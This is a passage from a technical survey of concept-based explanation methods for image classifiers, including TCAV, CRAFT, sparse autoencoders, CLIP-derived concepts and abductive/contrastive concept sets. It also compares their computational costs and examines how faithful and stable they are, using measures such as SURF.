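Researchers use "concept-based" for two different kinds of method. The first kind is a form of perturbation that uses better regions. Explain Any Concept, from 2023, uses a general-purpose segmentation model to divide a photograph into objects and their parts, then estimates a Shapley value for each one. UnCLE also hides named segments of the picture. A map of a dog's ears and legs is easier to read than a map of superpixels, but the analyst still has to fill in the hidden segments and run the classifier on the altered images, so missingness bias remains a problem. Hiding a zebra also still removes its stripes, outline and colours together.

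Other methods leave the pixels alone and change the network's activations. They divide the classifier into an encoder e, which turns the image into a list of numbers z, and a head h, which turns those numbers into class scores:

z = e(x), and f(x) = h(z).

In a ResNet50, z can be the 2,048 activations that enter the last layer, so the head is just that layer. A concept vector c is a direction in this activation space, and c · z can measure how strongly the concept is present in an image. The approach relies on the "linear representation hypothesis", the idea that networks represent recognisable properties as directions.

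Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers. A photograph of a zebra gives z = (3, 2), and the vector for "striped" is c = (0.6, 0.8). The strength of "striped" is then 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. Subtracting 3.4c from z leaves (0.96, −0.72), where the strength is zero. If the head calculates the score for "zebra" as z₁ + 2z₂, the score falls from 7 to −0.48. This calculation changes z rather than the photograph, so it needs no fill-in.

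This kind of explanation requires access to the activations, so it does not work on a commercial service that returns only class scores. Methods that hide segments can work on such a service.

### Concept vectors from labelled examples

Been Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in 2018. To find a vector for "striped", the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and runs the encoder on all of them. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups and points towards the striped side. A simpler alternative is to subtract the average activation of the random pictures from the average activation of the striped ones.

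The user has to choose each concept and find pictures of it, so TCAV can test a suspicion about stripes or hospital tags but can't identify concepts the user hasn't thought of.

### Concept vectors from clusters and factors

Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), which Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019, finds concepts without labels. It cuts photographs of one class into segments of several sizes, enlarges each segment to full image size, and runs the encoder on it. K-means clustering then groups segments with similar activations. The centre of each group is a concept vector, and a person works out its meaning by looking at the segments in the group. ACE pads each segment with a plain fill-in, which can distort the activations it uses to build the concepts.

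CRAFT, short for Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization, uses rectangular crops instead. Many modern networks are trained on crops, so these look less strange to the network than segments on a plain background. To explain a class, Fel, Picard and colleagues take the images that the classifier assigned to it, including its mistakes, and proceed as follows:

1. Cut random crops from the images and enlarge them to full size.
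2. Run the encoder on the n crops and put the activations in a table A, with one row for each crop.
3. Find two smaller tables, U and W, with no negative numbers, such that A ≈ UWᵀ.

The columns of W are the concept vectors, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. If a crop's row is (2, 0, 0.5), its activations are roughly twice the first concept vector plus half the third. For the class "chain saw", the crops with the largest amounts of each concept showed the saw's engine, its blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks.

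A concept can mix several things, because late layers merge the features of a class. To separate them, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer. When 73 volunteers judged whether a crop fitted better with the original group or the new subgroup, they chose the subgroup about 75% of the time.

### Dictionary learning

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that these methods solve versions of the same problem, called dictionary learning. The goal is to rebuild the activations from a small "dictionary" V of concept vectors, using a table U of amounts, with the smallest possible error:

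minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖².

The methods differ in the restrictions they place on U and V. K-means, used in ACE, allows each crop only one concept. The factorisation in CRAFT allows any mixture of concepts, as long as none of the amounts is negative. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept vectors to be at right angles. The table compares the three methods on ResNet50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. Lower is better in every column except the second.

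| Method | Rebuilding error | Share of amounts equal to zero | Change when the data change | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Factorisation without negative numbers | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

PCA rebuilds the activations most accurately, but it uses every concept for every crop and finds rather different concepts in different samples of the data. Because it finds directions in which the images vary, it may also miss a dog's head if every picture of a dog contains one. K-means gives the simplest and most stable description, but it cannot describe a crop that shows both a saw and a tree. Fel, Boutin and colleagues therefore prefer the factorisation as a compromise.

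Sparse autoencoders are another form of dictionary learning, which researchers also use to study language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that calculates the amounts directly from the activations, for example as u = ReLU(Bz + b). Its training adjusts B, b and the dictionary V to minimise

‖z − Vu‖² + λ Σ uₖ.

The second term penalises large amounts, so most of them become zero. The dictionary can contain thousands of concepts, more than there are numbers in z, while each image uses only a few. Once trained, the autoencoder computes the concept amounts for a new image in one quick step, whereas CRAFT has to solve a small optimisation problem for each image. A person still has to name each concept by looking at the images that contain the most of it.

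### Concept vectors from words

CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on captioned images, avoids the naming problem. Its image encoder and text encoder produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and a caption that describes it. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) put a word such as "harbour" into about 70 caption templates, including "a photo of a harbour" and "a blurry photo of the harbour". They average the text encoder's outputs, with some centring and rescaling, to get the concept vector.

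That vector belongs to CLIP, while the analyst wants to explain a different classifier. Canizales and colleagues connect the two with a linear map, choosing W and d to minimise the average of

‖Wz + d − CLIP(x)‖²

over the training images. A second map leads back. The analyst can then translate the classifier's activations into CLIP's space, erase "harbour" there, translate the result back and run the classifier's own head on it.

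The translation loses information. A round trip with nothing erased lowered the strength of "horns" in a set of test images from 0.77 to 0.65 for ResNet18 and from 0.99 to 0.44 for VGG19.

A concept vocabulary taken from words can be very large, so it has to be cut down. Canizales and colleagues started with about 13,000 words common in image captions, and removed any that lacked a clear meaning or were too similar to another concept or to a class name. They sorted the remaining 1,500 by average strength and kept the first 150 to 300, depending on the classifier. To check that a vocabulary was large enough, they erased all of its concepts at once and counted how often the prediction changed. If the prediction stays the same, the vocabulary does not cover what the classifier used.

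### Importance from gradients and from erasure

A concept can be present in the activations without affecting the output. TCAV measures its influence by the slope of the class score in the direction of the concept vector,

s = ∇h(z) · c,

where ∇h(z) is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images in which this slope is positive. If adding a little "striped" raises the "zebra" score in 80 out of 100 photographs of zebras, the TCAV score is 0.8.

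In the invented example, the slope is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Multiplying it by the strength, 3.4, gives 7.48, which is how far the score fell when "striped" was erased. The drop always equals the slope times the strength when the head is linear. But a linear head has the same slope for a given concept on every image, so its TCAV score for that concept can only be 0 or 1, and a concept that is barely present counts as much as a strong one.

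If an earlier layer is used, the head contains more of the network and is no longer linear. The slope then varies between images and becomes noisier, for the same reasons that gradient saliency is noisy. Fel, Picard and colleagues therefore use Sobol indices, as in the pixel method described earlier, but multiply the concept amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1 instead of masking parts of the image. Each test runs only the head.

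They compared the two rankings by removing concepts in order of importance, using more than 100,000 images. The class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking. The test somewhat favours Sobol indices because they are also computed by reducing the amounts of the concepts. The choice of importance measure matters less when the concepts come from the input to the last layer. For these concepts, Fel, Boutin and colleagues showed that several attribution methods, including occlusion and RISE applied to concepts, achieve the best possible scores on three measures of faithfulness.

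### Back to the picture

Knowing that "dirt" mattered does not show where the dirt is. The amount of dirt depends on the image's pixels, so an attribution method can explain that amount just as it would explain a class score. Fel, Picard and colleagues worked out how to calculate the necessary gradients through the factorisation, so each concept gets its own map.

They tested CRAFT with the experiment Colin and colleagues designed for attribution maps, in which people learn to predict a classifier's output. As before, a score of 1 means the explanations did not help.

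| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

In the last round of the husky task, people who had seen CRAFT's concepts and maps predicted 95.5% of the outputs correctly, compared with 62.9% without explanations. On the leaf task, CRAFT was only slightly ahead of gradient saliency, which scored 1.13. On the fox task, it did no better than the attribution maps. CRAFT was meant to show what the evidence is as well as where it is, so either its concepts did not capture the difference between the two species' ears or people could not see that difference in the examples.

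### One vocabulary for patches, images and datasets

Concept strengths, unlike attribution maps, can be meaningfully averaged over a dataset, because the number for "striped" refers to the same direction in every image, wherever the stripes are. An analyst can therefore use the same concepts to describe a patch, a photograph, a class or a whole dataset. Researchers call the amount of data that one explanation covers its data granularity.

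*Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (Wang, Tan and Wang, 2024) introduces PACE, a method for vision transformers built on this idea. A transformer produces a list of activations for each image patch. PACE assumes that these lists form K clouds, one for each concept, and describes cloud k by its centre μₖ and its spread Σₖ. The clouds are the explanation of the dataset, and the patches nearest to each centre show what the concept means. In a dataset of flowers, one cloud contained green stems and leaves and another contained purple petals.

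For a single patch j, PACE estimates the probability φⱼₖ that it belongs to each concept k. The probability is higher if the patch's activations are close to μₖ and if the concept is common in the rest of the image. For the whole image, PACE adds up the patches:

γₖ = αₖ + Σⱼ φⱼₖ aⱼ.

Here aⱼ is the attention weight of patch j, which controls how much the patch contributes to the transformer's summary of the image, and αₖ is a constant that helps keep the number of concepts per image small. Dividing γₖ by the sum of the γ values for all concepts gives roughly θₖ, the share of concept k in the image. Suppose four patches have attention weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the first two are certainly petal, the other two are certainly leaf, and each αₖ is negligible. The image is then 70% petal and 30% leaf, although each concept covers half of it.

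To find the clouds, PACE starts with a guess and alternates between two steps. It estimates the probabilities for every patch with the current clouds, and then moves each centre to the weighted average of the patches assigned to it:

μₖ = Σ φⱼₖ aⱼ eⱼ / Σ φⱼₖ aⱼ,

where eⱼ is the list of activations for patch j and both sums run over all the patches in the dataset. Two further terms in the training objective reward concepts that predict the classifier's output and that stay the same when the image changes slightly.

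Wang and colleagues tested PACE with 100 concepts on a set of simple coloured images and on photographs of flowers, cars and birds. They measured faithfulness by how accurately a linear model could predict the classifier's output from the explanation alone. They averaged the results over the four datasets.

| Method | Accuracy of predicted output | Relative change after altering the image |
|---|---|---|
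| PACE | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| SHAP | 0.44 | 2.02 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 1.57 |
| CRAFT | 0.15 | 1.85 |

The comparison gives PACE an advantage because its training directly rewards both properties the table measures. The first column shows only that PACE's concepts contain information about the output. A background of leaves could help predict the class "pincushion flower" even if the transformer ignored leaves, and PACE does not remove concepts to check whether the transformer uses them.

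### Smallest sets of concepts

Erasing one concept at a time has the same weakness as occlusion. If a classifier can recognise a ship from either "harbour" or "sea", neither seems to matter, because the other is still there when one is erased. In May 2026, Canizales and colleagues addressed this by applying the idea of smallest sufficient sets, described earlier for pixels, to concepts.

They define two kinds of explanation for an image that the classifier assigns to class k:

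- An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that is enough to keep the prediction. As long as these concepts remain, the classifier predicts k whichever of the other concepts the analyst erases.
- A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction while all the others remain.

Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside them would be enough. For the ship, {harbour} and {sea} are each abductive explanations, and {harbour, sea} is the only contrastive one. If the classifier needed both concepts, {harbour, sea} would instead be the only abductive explanation, and {harbour} and {sea} would each be contrastive.

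Let b be a list with a 1 for each concept that the analyst keeps and a 0 for each one erased, and let z_b be the resulting activations. A set X is sufficient if

h(z_b) = k for every b that keeps all of X.

With 300 concepts and a set of ten, there are 2^290 such lists, or about 2 × 10^87. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to a single run of the head by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction from k to another class. The analyst then only has to test the case in which everything outside X is erased. If the prediction is still k, it is also k for every other combination, because each can be reached by restoring concepts one by one, and by assumption none of those steps changes the prediction.

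The assumption is often false. The researchers took the most common explanations for ten groups of images, added up to ten random concepts to each and repeated the test. For abductive explanations, the prediction stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of the tests, depending on the group. A set that passes the quick test may therefore fail when another concept is added back, so passing does not provide the guarantee that the definition requires.

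Contrastive explanations are less affected when monotonicity fails. If erasing part of a set changes the prediction, that part is itself a smaller contrastive set. Canizales and colleagues proved that the quick definition therefore gives the same minimal sets with or without monotonicity. However, without monotonicity, an algorithm that shrinks a large set by trying to drop one concept at a time can still stop too early and return a set that contains a smaller explanation.

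### Ways to erase several concepts

Concept vectors overlap, so erasing one is harder than it appeared in the zebra example. Suppose the same network has a vector for "black-and-white", (1, 0), with a strength of 3 in the photograph. Erasing "striped" by simple subtraction also lowers the strength of "black-and-white" from 3 to 0.96, so part of the drop in the "zebra" score comes from weakening "black-and-white".

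Canizales and colleagues propose a method called Ortho, which makes the smallest change that sets the erased strengths to zero and leaves the others as they were. If the columns of C are the concept vectors and t lists the desired strengths, the new activations are

r = z − C(CᵀC)⁺(Cᵀz − t),

where ⁺ marks a generalised inverse, which also works when the vectors are not independent. For the zebra, r is (3, −2.25). "Striped" is now zero and "black-and-white" is still 3, but the activations have moved by 4.25 instead of 3.4, and the score falls to −1.5 instead of −0.48.

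Ortho was compared with two existing methods, SPLiCE and LEACE. SPLiCE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concept vectors and leaves out the ones being erased. This rewriting alone often changed VGG19's predictions, so SPLiCE was not used with that network. LEACE uses labelled training examples to change the activations so that no linear classifier can detect the concept, and it needs a new calculation for each set of concepts.

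### Searching for the sets

Each test takes only one run, but 300 concepts have 2^300 possible sets, which is too many to test them all. Canizales and colleagues therefore use three search algorithms. One of them, NaiveEnum, tests each concept alone and then every pair, skipping any set that contains an explanation it has already found. The researchers did not run it on sets larger than pairs.

XpEnum searches for both kinds of explanation together. Every abductive explanation must share at least one concept with every contrastive one. Otherwise the analyst could erase the whole contrastive set while keeping the abductive set intact, and the prediction would have to change and stay the same. XpEnum uses this fact to choose what to test:

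1. Propose a set that contains at least one concept from each contrastive explanation found so far, and that does not contain a known abductive explanation.
2. Erase everything outside the set and run the head.
3. If the prediction stays the same, drop concepts one at a time until only an abductive explanation remains.
4. If the prediction changes, the erased concepts contain a contrastive explanation, so shrink them in the same way.
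5. Repeat until there are no more sets to propose. The researchers allowed 250 rounds.

XpSatEnum starts with the explanations another algorithm found for individual images and tests each one on all the other images in the group.

### Explaining a shared mistake

The groups make the method useful beyond a single photograph. Canizales and colleagues define a behaviour as a set of images that have something in common, such as all the images of trucks that a network misclassifies. They find the explanations for each image and count how many images share each explanation.

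They tested CLIP as a classifier, two versions of ResNet18 and two of VGG19. The images came from RIVAL10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and EuroSAT, which has ten types of land in satellite pictures. Each behaviour included at most 700 images, and the groups of mistakes usually had fewer than 100. These are some of the most common explanations:

| Behaviour | Test | Concept | Share of images |
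|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 recognises cars | Keep only this concept | taxi | 86% |
| CLIP recognises frogs | Keep only this concept | reptile | 94% |
| ResNet18 mistakes trucks for another class | Erase this concept | van | 65% |
| VGG19 mistakes deer for cars | Erase this concept | traffic | 100% |

The result for deer suggests a cause that an engineer could check, for example by looking for roads in the pictures. "Keep only" also leaves in place any information in the activations that the vocabulary does not describe. But the researchers used only images whose prediction changed when they erased the whole vocabulary, so this leftover information was not enough by itself to preserve the prediction.

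A concept can also have a negative strength. For example, a negative strength for "flight" means that an image is less like "flight" than the average image. Keeping only the negative strength of "flight" preserved the prediction for 88% of the cars, which is reasonable because the network's other classes include planes and birds.

The searches found hundreds or thousands of explanations for some images, too many to read. But for each of the four behaviours that Canizales and colleagues examined most closely, at least one erasure method produced five or fewer explanations that together covered every image. Sets of one or two concepts usually applied to more images than larger sets did. The explanations depended on the erasure method. For the misclassified trucks, the most common contrastive explanation was "taxi" with Ortho, "van" with SPLiCE and "civic", presumably the Honda, with LEACE.

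### Joining concepts to maps

The text-based concepts have no location in the picture. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, describe a method that combines named concepts with an attribution map. It first builds a vocabulary for each class:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, lists visible features of the class, such as "yellow legs" or "long sharp beak" for a green heron.
2. GroundedSAM, a model that finds objects from a description, marks each feature in the training images.
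3. The method discards features that appear in fewer than 15% of the images of the class or cover too little of the object.
4. For each remaining feature, it subtracts the average activations of 100 segments showing other features from those of 100 segments showing this one.

This produced 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. To explain a photograph, ConEx compares each concept vector with the activations at every position in a late layer, which gives a map Mₖ of where the network detected concept k. It multiplies that by a map Rₖ from layer-wise relevance propagation, which shows where activations related to the concept contributed to the class score. The final map is

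Σₖ wₖ · Mₖ · Rₖ.

The weight wₖ is the relative drop in the class probability when the pixels showing concept k are set to zero. If blacking out the beak lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, the weight is 0.25. ConEx therefore still perturbs the image, and black patches can distort its weights just as they distort an occlusion map. Each concept also gets a class-level score, which is the sum of the values in its own map, averaged over the images of the class. This score can show, for example, that "blue eyes" matter for Siberian huskies.

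On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet50, Elisha and colleagues report deletion scores of 0.085 for ConEx and 0.133 for RISE, and insertion scores of 0.591 for ConEx and 0.540 for RISE. On FunnyBirds, a computer-generated dataset, ConEx scored 0.64 for ranking the parts correctly and RISE scored 0.54. The FunnyBirds result is better evidence because the test needs no fill-in. But the researchers gave ConEx the list of parts, so we learn little from this result about how well it finds concepts by itself.

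The way ConEx chooses its vocabulary limits what it can reveal. Snow is not a feature of a husky and does not cover the dog, so it would probably never enter the vocabulary. If a classifier relied on snow to recognize huskies, ConEx could then produce a map that looks sensible but leaves out the snow. ConEx also makes maps only for convolutional networks. It can evaluate concepts for vision transformers but not locate them, because the patches exchange information in every layer.

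### What the computation costs

Concept methods can require little computation because the encoder, which performs most of the model's operations, runs only once per image. With 20 concepts, erasing each one and each pair takes 20 + 190 = 210 runs of the head per image. The 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set therefore require 50,000 runs of the encoder and 10.5 million runs of the head.

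The last layer of a ResNet50 needs about 2 million multiplications, compared with about 4 billion for the whole network. The 10.5 million head runs therefore take about as much arithmetic as 5,000 full model runs, which brings the total to the equivalent of about 55,000 full runs. RISE would need 400 million for the same photographs. On a processor that would take more than seven days to run RISE, 55,000 full runs would take about a minute and a half, not counting the arithmetic for erasing the concepts.

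Real vocabularies are larger. With 300 concepts, each image has 45,150 single concepts and pairs to test, or about 2.3 billion for the dataset. The head runs would still take far less arithmetic than RISE, but erasing the concepts and moving between the two sets of activations also take time. Canizales and colleagues measured these times for groups of 700 images. The last column assumes the time grows in proportion to the number of images.

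| Search and erasure method | 700 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| XpEnum with Ortho or SPLiCE | 5–10 minutes | 6–12 hours |
| NaiveEnum with Ortho or SPLiCE | 1.5–2 hours | 4–6 days |
| XpSatEnum with SPLiCE | about 2 hours | about 6 days |
| XpSatEnum with Ortho | about 5 hours | about 15 days |
| XpEnum with LEACE | often more than 10 hours | often more than 4 weeks |

XpSatEnum's running time could grow faster than this, because a larger group also produces more explanations to test on every image. An exhaustive search for pairs can evidently take almost as long as making a RISE map of every photograph, though the comparison is rough because the RISE estimate is for different processors and networks. A concept method saves time only if the vocabulary is small or the search is selective.

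For each photograph, ConEx needs one masked image per concept of the class, plus a forward and a backward pass. ImageNet classes average 3.6 concepts, so the validation set requires about 180,000 runs on masked images. Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that ConEx is slower than Grad-CAM.

Finding the concepts is separate work, done once for each classifier. Getting vectors from text takes the least work. For 300 concepts and 70 templates, CLIP has to encode 21,000 short captions, and fitting the maps between CLIP and the classifier takes one run of each network on the training images. PACE needs the activations of the training images and repeated passes over them to find the clouds. Factorisation can take much more computation, because each class has its own concepts. Fel, Boutin and colleagues used 16,000 images per class in their comparison. At that rate, all 1,000 ImageNet classes would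 take 16 million encoder runs, over 300 times as many as the 50,000 photographs themselves require. TCAV takes little computation, but somebody has to collect example pictures for every concept.

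## Are concept-level explanations more reliable?

A list of concepts such as "dirt" and "ski pants" is easier to read than a heat map and often takes less computation to produce, but it can still be wrong. Erasing a concept is also a perturbation, but of the activations instead of the pixels. Concept vectors depend on the example pictures and the software settings, much as attribution maps depend on which regions are removed and what replaces them.

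### Rebuilding the class scores

If a classifier recognises zebras by their stripes, the amount of "striped" in an image and the importance of that concept should together predict the "zebra" score. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, turned this idea into a measure called Surrogate Faithfulness, or SURF. Let uᵢₖ be the amount in an image of the k-th concept that a method found for class i, and αᵢₖ the importance that the method gave it. SURF predicts the score for class i as

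ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ uᵢₖ

and compares the predictions with the real scores for all classes.

In the invented zebra example, "striped" had a strength of 3.4 and a slope of 2.2. Using the slope as the importance gives a predicted score of 7.48, close to the real score of 7. For another image with activations (0, 3), the same explanation predicts 5.28, while the real score is 6.

The formula is simple because a person reading the explanation has to do a similar calculation in their head. A complicated formula might recover the right scores from an explanation even if a reader would learn very little from it.

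SURF reports the average error in the class scores. It also converts the real and predicted scores into probabilities, P and P̂, and calculates

½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − P̂ᵢ|,

which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for the worst possible one.

### Random concepts should score worse

Two older concept methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, came with their own measures of faithfulness. The ICE measure rebuilds the activations from the concept amounts and runs the classifier's head on them. The ConceptSHAP measure trains a small network to do the rebuilding. Neither measure uses the importance scores, so a method could rank its concepts in completely the wrong order and still get the same score.

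Kumar and Ahuja tested all three measures on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The classifier was a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the object classes of the Caltech-101 dataset. For a perfect explanation, they took the concept vectors and importances directly from the weights of the classifier's last layer. They then randomized the importances, and finally the concept vectors as well. The table gives the probability error, where lower is better.

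| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

The completely random explanation got the best score on the ConceptSHAP measure. Random directions still carry information about the image, and a network with about a million adjustable parameters can probably learn to extract it. When Kumar and Ahuja trained that network with a different objective, all three explanations got the same poor score.

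This check favored SURF because SURF's formula has the same form as the classifier's last layer. An explanation copied from that layer was therefore bound to score perfectly. But the failures of the other two measures do not depend on this advantage.

The check also showed a weakness in the common shortcut of counting how often the explanation and the classifier agree on the top class. With random importances, SURF's predictions still had the right top class for 97.5% of images, although the probabilities as a whole were badly wrong.

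### Seven popular methods

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods that find concepts without labels, allowing each five concepts per class. CDISCO uses a technique closely related to PCA. MCD describes each concept with several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD adds a segmentation model to make the concepts easier to recognise.

| Method | Probability error | Same top class | Rank correlation of class scores |
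|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |

They concluded that none of the seven was faithful. CRAFT's probability error was almost the same as that of a completely random explanation, although CRAFT usually identified the top class and the random explanation almost never did. This was also the easiest case, because the last layer is linear, so a perfect linear explanation of it exists.

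One could object that the test uses CRAFT for something it wasn't designed to do. CRAFT learns its "shovel" concepts only from images that the classifier labelled "shovel", while SURF uses them to predict the "shovel" score of every image, including pictures of cats. Kumar and Ahuja themselves give this as one reason for the poor results. CRAFT's importances are also shares of variance, which are not meant to add up to a class score. However, the rank correlation was only 0.068, even though it ignores the overall scale of the scores.

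CRAFT's concepts may be good enough for listing what the classifier associates with shovels. But they are a poor basis for explaining why it ranked "shovel" above the second-ranked class, because that requires an accurate account of both classes' scores.

The sparse autoencoder probably did best because it learns one set of concepts for all classes. In a separate test on a network that estimates age from faces, the autoencoder's predictions differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO. MCD, HU-MCD and ICE account for the full class score only by including a leftover part of the activations that no concept describes and the user never sees.

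Finding more concepts did not reliably help. CRAFT, ICE, CDISCO and ConceptSHAP improved only slightly or got worse on at least one error measure. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, then levelled off. The HU-MCD paper had reported that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD on a deletion test, but with SURF this was true only when both methods used few concepts.

SURF works only on the last layer. It also does not measure whether people can understand the concepts, so a set of 2,048 meaningless directions could get a perfect score.

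### Side effects of erasing a concept

Kumar and Ahuja reject concept-deletion tests for the same reasons that critics reject pixel-deletion tests. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, may disturb other concepts, and may produce activations unlike any a real image would cause.

Canizales and colleagues measured some of these side effects while checking their method, which erases concepts in CLIP's space and translates the result back to the classifier. They trained a second set of concept vectors on labelled pictures, so that a strength near 1 means the concept is present and one near 0 means it is absent.

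For ResNet18 and a set of pictures containing horns, the strength of "horns" was 0.65 after the features were mapped into CLIP's space and back with nothing erased. Erasing "horns" lowered it only to 0.42, so about two thirds of the signal remained. The direction CLIP associates with the word "horns" evidently differs from the direction that best detects horns in pictures. If a prediction stays the same after "horns" is erased, the classifier may therefore still be using the horns in the picture.

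Erasing "wings" from the same pictures had little effect on the strength of "horns", which fell from 0.65 to 0.61. Erasing was less selective in pictures of things with wheels but no ears. Erasing "wheels" lowered the strength of "wheels" from 0.92 to 0.79, but erasing "ears" also lowered it, to 0.84. The translation may have caused part of both drops.

Canizales and colleagues also tried translating the activations back with the first map's mathematical inverse instead of a separately trained map. Erasing "wheels" then raised its strength from 0.93 to 10.6. They attribute this to the altered activations lying slightly outside the usual range, and they chose the trained map because it gave more sensible results. But sensible concept strengths do not guarantee that the classifier's head will respond to the altered activations as it would to those of a real photograph.

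Their monotonicity test suggests the same problem. For satellite pictures of rivers that ResNet18 had mistaken for cropland, restoring a few random concepts changed the prediction in nearly half of the tests. Some of the restored concepts may have been real evidence for another class. The head may also have responded erratically to an unusual mixture of concepts, and the test cannot separate these causes. A useful control would erase random directions that move the activations by the same distance and count how often the prediction changes.

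LEACE erases a concept more thoroughly, by removing every linear trace of it. But if harbours and the sea usually appear together, erasing "harbour" also removes some of the evidence of the sea, so a drop in the "ship" score could come from losing either one.

### Different pictures, different concepts

Methods such as TCAV need a probe dataset, a set of images labelled with the concepts they contain. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters. They used two common probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same ResNet18, which classified scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields.

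Their simplest method predicted the network's output from the labelled concepts in each image. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink", but with Pascal they were "plaything" and "road". The explanation for "cornfield" included "field" and "plant" with ADE20k, and "tire" and "dog" with Pascal.

NetDissect, which names individual neurons after the concepts they respond to, had the same problem. Of the 123 neurons that Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled with both datasets, 60 received very different names. One was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

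For TCAV, they used each dataset to calculate vectors for the same 32 concepts, then compared the directions of the two vectors for each concept. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The average similarity was less than 0.1, and the similarity for "bag" was 0.006, although the vectors from both datasets detected their concepts well.

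Two very different vectors can both work because many directions in a large activation space separate the same pictures. If most of the dogs in one dataset lie on sofas, a vector that partly measures sofas will detect dogs there. The two vectors also came from very different numbers of examples, since dogs appeared in 12% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset similar to the classifier's training data, but few large datasets have concept labels. Vectors from captions don't require labels, but they depend on what CLIP has learned. The explanation also depends on the erasure method, as the three different answers for the misclassified trucks showed.

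### Different training runs

Some concept methods also give different results when an analyst repeats them with the same data source. In TCAV, a new set of random pictures gives a slightly different concept vector. *α-TCAV: A Unified Framework for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) shows that the vector's variance is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of pictures, so using four times as many pictures halves the typical error.

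In tests with "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" on ImageNet, *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off. This happens because the score depends only on the sign of each slope. Suppose 80 of 100 zebra photographs have clearly positive slopes, 10 have clearly negative ones and 10 have slopes very close to zero. Tiny changes in the concept vector can flip the signs of the last 10, so the TCAV score can land anywhere between 0.8 and 0.9. Averaging the slopes themselves would reduce this problem, because slopes near zero would hardly affect the average.

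Sparse autoencoders start from random numbers, and different starts can lead to different concepts. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces*, trained five autoencoders with 4,096 concepts each on the same activations from SigLIP2, a model that connects images with text. When they matched the concepts of each pair of autoencoders as closely as possible, the average cosine similarity of the matches was only 0.16.

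But most of these concepts were rarely active. The 512 most active ones accounted for about 99% of all concept activity, and their average similarity was 0.92. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore argue that the instability is misleading and that the concepts the model uses most are reliable.

That defence works well for describing a model's general behaviour, but less well for finding rare faults. The unstable concepts included recognisable things such as yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. A hospital tag that appears on a few X-rays could be equally rare, and one autoencoder might find it while another missed it. High activity also shows that a concept helps rebuild the activations, but the concept may not affect a class score.

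Sparse autoencoders for language models show a similar split. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable concepts carried most of the information relevant to the model's predictions, while each unstable one had little effect. Different training runs often found the same small group of dimensions behind the unstable concepts but divided it into concepts differently, so the unstable concepts were not just noise.

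In such cases the group of dimensions is more trustworthy than any single concept vector within it. This may also help explain why MCD, which uses several directions per concept, scored better on SURF than most methods that use one. However, a group of directions is harder to name than a single one.

### Does "bathtub" mean bathtub?

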